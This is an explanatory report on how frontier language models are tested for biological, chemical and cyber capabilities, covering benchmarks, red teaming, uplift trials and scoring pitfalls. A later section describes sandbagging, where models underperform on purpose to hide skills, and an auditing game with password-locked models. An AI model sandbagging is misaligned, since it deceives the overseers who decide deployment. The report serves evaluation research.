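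Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. During one training run, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

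Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) at every k they tested, which suggests that demonstrations can teach what reinforcement learning did not. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy in two smaller models without raising pass@k at large k.

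A later result is weaker evidence for this side than it sounds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but it also solved them on 23.5% of single tries, so they were never far beyond its ability. In another experiment, training well past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

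Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) controlled which methods a model knew. They created arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems were easiest to solve forwards and others backwards. One model learned only the forward method, another learned only the backward method, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three scored about 80% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, on harder problems, the first two leveled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which problem. None of the models invented a method it hadn't seen. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

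The best counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), in which a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of puzzles within 128 attempts, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. This doesn't prove that the skill was absent before training. But if the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000, which makes it hard to call the skill latent.

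Other evidence concerns combinations of skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practiced problems made by joining two simpler ones and then attempted problems with three parts. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of steps, an improvement that pass@k alone doesn't show.

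The base model doesn't always catch up with the trained one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter base model's pass@k overtook its trained version's as k grew, but the 32-billion-parameter base model's never did. The paper also warns that pass@k changes with the sampling settings.

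The dispute is partly about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat chaining familiar steps together as an improvement to an existing strategy, while *Composition-RL* treats it as evidence of new skills. For dangerous capabilities, this distinction matters less than whether the model can chain the steps, since a harmful project may consist of many steps it can already do separately. Present evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes occasional successes reliable and can sometimes build new combinations. There is much less evidence that it produces entirely new methods. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they may underestimate what the much longer training runs at leading developers achieve.

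Evaluators can use pass@k on a snapshot to estimate which skills the next round of reinforcement learning might make reliable. Training can exceed this estimate, as the puzzle result shows.

### Attackers with little data and attackers with much

An attacker with little data can use a latent skill but would struggle to teach a new one. A few good demonstrations may be enough to bring out a latent skill, and if it is hidden along with skills in other subjects, the demonstrations may not have to be about the dangerous subject. A developer that publishes a model's parameters should therefore assume that other people will find the model's latent skills. An attacker without demonstrations can try reinforcement learning, but this requires a reliable way to grade attempts and a model that sometimes succeeds. Software can check whether a hacking puzzle has been solved, but checking a biological protocol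 may take weeks of laboratory work.

An attacker with plenty of data, computing power and expert help can teach a model skills it lacks, so a missing skill is less reassuring. The model's existing knowledge then mainly affects how much money and time the attacker needs. Even a well-equipped team may gain little in some subjects. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, training on a few hundred more hacking puzzles barely improved the score. Evaluators who fine-tune a model can make their results more useful by reporting scores at several amounts of training data, because a model that crosses a danger threshold after ten examples calls for different precautions from one that needs a hundred thousand.

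## How are dangerous capabilities tested, and what do current models show?

Evaluators choose what to test as well as how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Exams are the quickest tests, since a model can finish one in minutes and software can mark it. The most realistic test is a trial in which people with and without the model attempt the same work, but a trial can take months and cover only a few tasks. Laboratory troubleshooting questions, long tasks on a computer and conversations with experts fall between the two in speed and realism. In biology, models outscored most experts on exams before anyone could show that the models helped beginners much in a laboratory, and researchers disagree about why.

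### Multiple-choice questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public exam in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together academics and technical consultants to write it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, explain that developers' own tests were private and covered only a few ways of causing harm, which left outside researchers with little to work with. The exam cost more than $200,000 to develop. The paper reports 3,668 questions, each with four choices, while the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave an earlier count of 4,157.

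A public exam about weapons could teach people about them. The question writers began with threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would take, and then asked about knowledge close to the dangerous parts. Some questions cover research that a person would have to understand before starting the dangerous work, and others cover a neighboring topic or a single component of a larger attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The team left the most hazardous questions out of the public version and followed US export-control rules.

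The biology questions cover a project from the first idea through building and testing, and concentrate on diseases that could cause a pandemic. The cybersecurity questions cover an intrusion from gathering information about the target to what the attacker does once inside. In one check, the Center for AI Safety tested whether these public questions are a fair substitute for hazardous ones that were kept private. When researchers removed a model's knowledge of the public material, the model also lost the knowledge it needed to answer the private questions.

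According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The usual baseline is random guessing rather than an expert's score. OpenAI reports a normal accuracy of 84.8% on a 400-question sample of WMDP for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest Llama-3 chat model, from 2024, had already scored about 85% on the biology questions. The two sets of questions differ, but WMDP evidently no longer distinguishes between models that otherwise differ greatly in ability.

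### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail, and a beginner may not know why. OpenAI suspects that laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It is especially interested in troubleshooting and in tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work. The company uses four tests of these skills to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold.

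The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and the writers left out overtly hazardous material.

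This way of scoring makes everyone look worse than they are. If a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, the expert gets the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). At 90% per statement, the figure would be 53%. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.78%, so Astra's lead may come from making about half as many mistakes per statement as the experts, which is impressive but less dramatic than the gap in raw scores.

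In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

ProtocolQA, originally a multiple-choice test from the research organization FutureHouse, is based on common published laboratory procedures. The question writers put a serious error into a procedure, described the result, and asked how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of these into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model has no options to choose from.

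OpenAI made TroubleshootingBench because the published procedures may be in a model's training data. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about subtle mistakes, such as poor mixing technique, and other experts reviewed their work. OpenAI's remaining test, 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, covers all five stages of creating a biological threat. Its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field.

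| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Expert baseline | Astra, raw score | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
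| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

For three of the tests, the baseline is roughly the score that only one expert in five exceeded. On the tacit knowledge test, it is the score from always giving the experts' most common answer, which will often be higher than a typical expert would score alone. The groups were small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three of them, so recruiting a different group could change it noticeably.

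ProtocolQA uses well-known procedures with glaring errors in them, yet it is the only test on which Astra stayed below the baseline after OpenAI allowed for refusals. The short-answer format can't fully explain this, because TroubleshootingBench uses it too. OpenAI counted three passes out of four and treated the model as High as a precaution, but noted that more trials in real laboratories could change that conclusion.

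OpenAI is thinking of retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated, meaning that models have reached about the highest score the test allows and further progress won't show. TroubleshootingBench may be saturated even though scores are well below 100%. Scores have also leveled off on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, Sol 66.5% and Astra 65.9%. On SecureBio's 96 written questions about very rare expert knowledge, Astra scored 61.6%, below Sol's 67.6%. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether models have stopped improving at this kind of question or the questions they still get wrong have debatable answers.

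### Longer tasks in biology

A model that can answer questions about an experiment may be unable to plan and run one. SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests whether an agent with a computer can do several tasks involved in assembling DNA, including writing code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares the results with those of PhD biologists who had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two in coding. Leading models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks requiring biological creativity. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on all three tasks, although it sometimes lost marks for small errors such as wrong indentation in its code.

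Refusals were harder to score here than in an exam. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at one ABC-Bench task, but usually still gave a partly correct answer. In another SecureBio test, with nine tasks in which an agent uses specialist AI tools to design proteins, the model sometimes did part or all of the work after saying it couldn't help. Discarding every attempt that contains a refusal would therefore lose some evidence of what the model can do.

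An agent may also be able to rebuild a tool that its makers chose not to release. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, which tests whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. SecureBio ran six ReproBAIT tasks on a helpful-only version of Astra, which reached 83% of the performance in the original papers. Sol reached 69%. If agents get much better at this, withholding a tool's code will do less to prevent misuse.

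OpenAI has separate tests for its higher threshold, Critical, which covers helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In these tests, the model mostly has to predict the results of real but unpublished experiments, so it can't have read the answers. Astra was below OpenAI's threshold on all four current tests.

| Prediction task | Measure | Best result from any Astra version | Threshold |
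|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell assemble | rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a protein's function | share of variation explained | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well viruses enter cells of different species | composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves | prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These thresholds have weaker support than the ones for laboratory troubleshooting because no human experts took the tests. OpenAI calls them preliminary and set them after internal discussion and consultation with outside experts, which included a survey of 14 people for three of the four thresholds. Astra improved on Sol's score of 0.30 on the protein function task but did no better than Sol's 0.529 on the viral shell task.

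Two older design tests, both since retired by OpenAI, show how a low score can come from a poor test. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, without being told that exactly one did. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol 7.6%. A model that knew there was one right answer could have scored about 20% by guessing, and OpenAI found that some interim models had worked this out from the name of a software setting. The other test graded DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a model could improve its score by learning to imitate the program's mistakes without getting better at real biology.

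*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further tests used on the newer GPT-6.2 models. In one, a model has to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In another, GPT-6.2 Astra was put in charge of a simulated laboratory, where it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the laboratory test would be worrying.

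### Breaking into software

An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is easier to check than advice about an experiment, because it either works or it doesn't. Cybersecurity tests therefore tend to measure success directly, without a human baseline.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for each stage on the way to taking control. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated, because Astra's training data probably included information about old flaws. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

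OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the release. The two versions may not use the same scale, so the drop from 100% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorized. The comparison with Sol is more useful, as is Astra's discovery and use of two previously unknown flaws during the test.

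ExploitGym is a stricter test, with 869 known flaws in a wider range of software and no credit for partial progress. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4% for Astra, while noze lists 30.3% for Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can understand 262 compiled programs without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts and Sol 68.7%.

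OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real, well-defended software in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found new flaws in an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal.

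Outside testers at Irregular, a security company, found a large improvement, but a less complete one than OpenAI's experts found. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Test conditions may partly explain the difference. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem), while Irregular's tests had no internet access. Because a score is a lower bound, OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence of what Astra can do than Irregular's failures are of what it can't. Neither set of tests shows how many critical systems it could defeat.

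### Expert red teaming

Some questions about a model are too open-ended for a fixed test, and specialists red-team the model to answer them. They judge its answers against their own experience and what a person could find elsewhere, so two specialists can disagree about similar answers.

After such tests, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Most of the biology reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 could manage most steps but left narrow gaps, and none considered it a world-leading expert. The chemistry reviewers disagreed more. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, the previous model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

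Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. When they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. The model's refusals kept two of the scientists from finding out how much it knew about their fields. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution about practical details probably limits its value to novices, but that experienced people could still use its high-level advice.

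For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test a helpful-only version using the short, vague prompts of someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. They found the model weak at combining known biology into new threats, according to the passage Turner quotes. This is consistent with SecureBio's experience, because inventing a project from nothing is harder than planning one from a stated aim. Short prompts also test what a novice would get, and an expert who pushed harder might get more. OpenAI kept the detailed findings secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't check the experts' judgment.

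Red teaming can show that a model is able to produce something dangerous. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that it is much less able to show whether beginners in general would do better with the model than without it. Measuring that difference requires a control group of beginners who work without the model.

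### Trials with people

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran such a trial in which participants wrote attack plans in four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN). They recruited people with a little knowledge of the subject. In chemistry, for example, participants needed at least one college-level course but could not have completed a major or minor. Every scenario aimed at 100 or more casualties. One group planned with ordinary web search, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design lets the researchers measure how much the model helps people create a plan separately from how much it helps them improve an existing one.

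Experts who did not know which group had written a plan graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. In more than one area, plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction. But the trial confirmed a material improvement over web search only for radiological scenarios. The quality of a model's instructions is therefore a poor guide to how much the model helps people beyond what they could already do, perhaps because they can find adequate instructions elsewhere or because they struggle to use good ones. The model may still have improved plans in other areas, and the result applies to one pre-release model. Grading written plans also leaves out the practical work of carrying them out.

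In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, which ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no procedures to follow.

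Of the 77 people who could use models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not exclude a sizable effect in either direction.

Other measures were more favorable to the models. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group succeeded about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing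 the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

One explanation for the modest benefit is that laboratory work depends on physical skill that text can't convey. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to join and how, a step that requires no manual skill.

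The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as getting this step right, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Those 29 may also have been the more careful workers, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with the right pieces. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that manual skill was the whole problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. The researchers expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with Astra or Mythos 5.1.

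Researchers also disagree about how much inexperience protects the public. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's lack of practice is a poor defense. The Active Site trial partly supports this, because more than half of each group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. It also shows that learning separate skills is easier than combining them, since only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence. A determined person could take longer than eight weeks, but would have to manage without a ready-made laboratory.

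### From a high score to a real danger

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model may only be producing text that sounds dangerous, so the jailbreak doesn't prove that the model has dangerous knowledge. Researchers had reported that jailbreaks could get mainstream models to answer nearly every request on a standard list of harmful ones. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what four models knew by asking them factual questions about illegal drugs, weapons and financial fraud. In open-ended answers, the models produced only about 17% to 28% of the key terms that a correct answer should contain. They got 62% to 67% of true-or-false questions right, where guessing would score 50%.

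The models did better on multiple-choice questions, scoring 41% to 62%. Yan and colleagues asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and gave credit only if all three answers were correct, so random guessing would score under 2%. The models had clearly learned some of the material, even if they could not reproduce enough of it to give a full account. All four are well behind current models, so their exact scores are weak evidence of what Astra or Mythos 5.1 can do.

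A second finding, from Yan and colleagues, probably matters more now. Language models used to judge whether an answer is harmful tend to flag a malicious tone whether or not the content is accurate. Many jailbreak studies use these judges, so their scores may count inaccurate answers as dangerous. Human experts or a practical check can catch these errors but cost much more.

Cybersecurity tests are closer to real harm, because an exploit that takes over the current release of a browser in a laboratory would need little change to be useful to an attacker. But an attacker also has to avoid detection. On Irregular's short challenges, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion.

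Chemical capabilities are tested much less thoroughly than biological ones. OpenAI puts biological and chemical risks in one category, and all ten of its own tests for that category in Astra's system card are biological. It prioritizes biology because a biological attack could do more damage, and it uses the results to set the level for both subjects. This may be a sensible way to choose safeguards, but a virology score is poor evidence of what a model can do in chemistry, since a model could improve at one much faster than at the other. WMDP includes chemistry questions, but they test knowledge rather than practical skill. The trial by Gupta and colleagues gives more direct evidence because it compared people with and without a model on chemical scenarios. It confirmed no material uplift, but participants only wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

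## Can a low score be trusted?

A low score is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacked the skill. A model can also fail because it refuses part of the task, has poor tools, runs out of computing budget or holds back on purpose. The score looks the same in every case, so evaluators have to examine how the model failed and what they allowed it to use.

### Remaining refusals and faulty tests

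A helpful-only model can still refuse or underperform. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 did so on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. The experts who red-teamed the model mostly used this version, and they found overoptimistic plans, guesses presented as fact and few original ideas. These weaknesses were Anthropic's main reason for concluding that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model. The finished model shows similar weaknesses, so the company kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

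Taylor and colleagues warn that training aimed only at open refusals might teach a model to give worse answers instead, which is harder to see. Evaluators who counted refusals would see fewer of them and think the training had worked.

Changes to the testing software can also move scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and they may well be noise. But anyone comparing a new model's score with an older model's published score could mistake a difference caused by the software for a difference in ability.

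A faulty grader can limit how high any model scores. On SEC-bench Pro, models look for 183 known flaws in programs that run JavaScript. OpenAI found that the public grading software couldn't accurately trace a failure to its cause, so some errors would have remained no matter how good the model was. OpenAI now has another agent check the attempts.

The result also depends on who asks the questions. Anthropic had some of its science fellows red-team Mythos 5.1, and they found they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. According to Anthropic, getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers who have worked with language models for a long time.

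### The dispute over Mythos 5.1's RNA test

Evaluators can repair a broken grader, but it is less clear how large a computing budget a model should get. Outside reviewers raised this question about one of Anthropic's tests, which uses RNA, a chain molecule similar to DNA. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified laboratory measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Anthropic treats the test as an early sign of the ability to design new biological sequences. A person developing a novel weapon would need that ability, but it would be far from enough.

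Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on it eight times under similar limits and eight times under looser ones.

| | People | Mythos 5.1, main test | Mythos 5.1, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | two to three hours | two hours of tool use | 24 hours of tool use |
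| Tokens | not applicable | one million | two million |
| Earlier attempts to learn from | none | none | eight graded reports by an older model |

In the main test, Mythos 5.1's average score was above the 75th percentile of the human participants in design and above the 90th in prediction. One of its eight runs beat the best participant at prediction. Anthropic had set two thresholds, the 75th percentile and the best participant's score, and reported that the model passed the lower one.

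The reviewers thought the comparison favored the people. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. Two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, so the reviewers presumably also counted other costs, such as the model's graphics processor. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing power, to show how its score changed as the budget grew, or to justify the limit.

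Equal budgets would make the comparison with people fairer, but they are the wrong standard for judging the risk, because Anthropic's threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could spend far more than $750 on a design problem. A more useful test would keep raising the budget until the score stopped improving.

Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in the larger-budget runs, which suggests that the main test had not reached the limit of the model's ability. But Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the available information all at once, so the result doesn't show how much computing power alone would help. No people took the larger-budget version of the test.

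The reviewers still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. A higher RNA score would probably not have changed this conclusion, because the score was already high and Anthropic based its decision on other evidence. Its experts had found that the model rarely offered original ideas, built on a user's plan instead of questioning it, and sometimes misreported the results of published studies. Better prompts and software helped with some of these problems, but Anthropic says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

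One of Anthropic's exercises points the other way. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Mythos 5.1 may therefore make up for much of the missing expertise on some problems, though the gap between specialists and other biologists is smaller than the one CB-2 describes.

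The reviewers mainly objected that the verdict depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had given the government's researchers earlier systems at several stages of development.

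Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same conclusion because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the same weaknesses.

### Models that may be holding back

A larger budget won't help if the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI conceded in September 2026 that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging covertly, though OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the evidence for this comes largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection. Models sometimes reason about how a test will grade or monitor them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

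Taylor and colleagues measured how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. One team of three or four people prepared five models and password-locked two of them to hide a skill. A second team of the same size, the evaluators, had to find those two without knowing how the models were made. The evaluators could compare each model with a small one they knew to be harmless, but not with the other four, because evaluators in practice often have a single unfamiliar model to judge. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both locked models and at 50% or less for the other three. A referee also had to find their evidence clear.

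In the first round, the evaluators had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. In the second round, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly. They would have got two or three right on average by tossing a coin for each model.

| Model | Hidden skill | Estimated probability of sandbagging, first round | Second round |
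|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | many subjects | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | none | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | none | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | none | 95% | 95% |

After the first round, the evaluators wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident anyone should deploy. The exact percentages may not be fully reliable, because the rules rewarded confident answers and the team probably exaggerated.

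Changing the prompt misled the evaluators more than it helped them. They tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. An 8-point gain on hacking puzzles correctly raised their suspicion of Oak. But harmless models often improved as much or more, and Cedar improved less than the small comparison model. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to the size of a normal gain.

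Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. Cedar's score rose sharply in one subject after another, and the evaluators changed their minds about it. They ran out of time before they could train Oak on hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and they think the gain was large enough that it would have convinced the evaluators.

Training the models not to refuse had no effect on the hidden skills. A developer can therefore make a good helpful-only version that still underperforms. A monitor for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity flagged Cedar in the first round, but the evaluators didn't trust it enough to rely on it, partly because it also reacted to harmless stylistic quirks in other models.

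The false alarms are at least as worrying as the misses, because an evaluator who suspects every weak model can't clear any of them. Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The evaluators also had the original under its real name, yet they put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. They expected a larger model to do better, and they found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Software that reviewed transcripts made a similar mistake with Baobab. It took Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on difficult science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an unremarkable score.

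In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the evaluators caught one of the two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. Sandbagging is evidently much harder to detect when someone is trying to mislead the evaluators. Ten models and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate an error rate, and all the sandbagging models had been trained directly to underperform. A model that underperformed strategically, without being trained to, might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the tests.

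Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples of the test task even if no one suspects sandbagging. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do after training, without having to decide whether it was hiding anything. Outside testers often lack the access and correct examples needed for this training.

### Scores that are too high

Training on the test task can also produce a score that means very little. One task in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After a single demonstration, most models, harmless or not, reached nearly 100% because they could repeat the moves they had seen.

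Evaluators often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one, so if the older model's score is too high, the new model's improvement looks smaller than it is. An inflated score is therefore not necessarily a safer mistake than a low one.

The Astra system card describes one case of contamination, the ExploitBench run in which Astra failed to exploit the browser flaw OpenAI had given it and then recalled a different one. The test gives full marks for the assigned flaw to any attempt that gains full control. The score still has some meaning, because a remembered exploit is as useful as a new one against a computer that hasn't been updated, but it is a poor guide to how well Astra would do with a flaw that nobody has written about.

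The other case is a shortcut in OpenAI's retired protein-binding test, where a software setting with "single_true" in its name gave away the answer format. If a correct answer meant naming the exact set of binding proteins among the five candidates, a model guessing at random among the 32 possible sets would succeed about 3% of the time, while one that knew there was only one binding protein would succeed 20% of the time. The leak could therefore have taken a model most of the way to OpenAI's 30% warning level. Astra itself scored zero, so a reader comparing it with one of those interim versions might have concluded that it had got worse at biology.

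Using unpublished results doesn't completely rule out contamination. The protein in OpenAI's newer test of mutations is well known, and other researchers have studied some of its mutations. OpenAI therefore gives the model the results for about half the mutations, including the well-studied ones, and scores its predictions for the rest.

### What a "not found" result has to report

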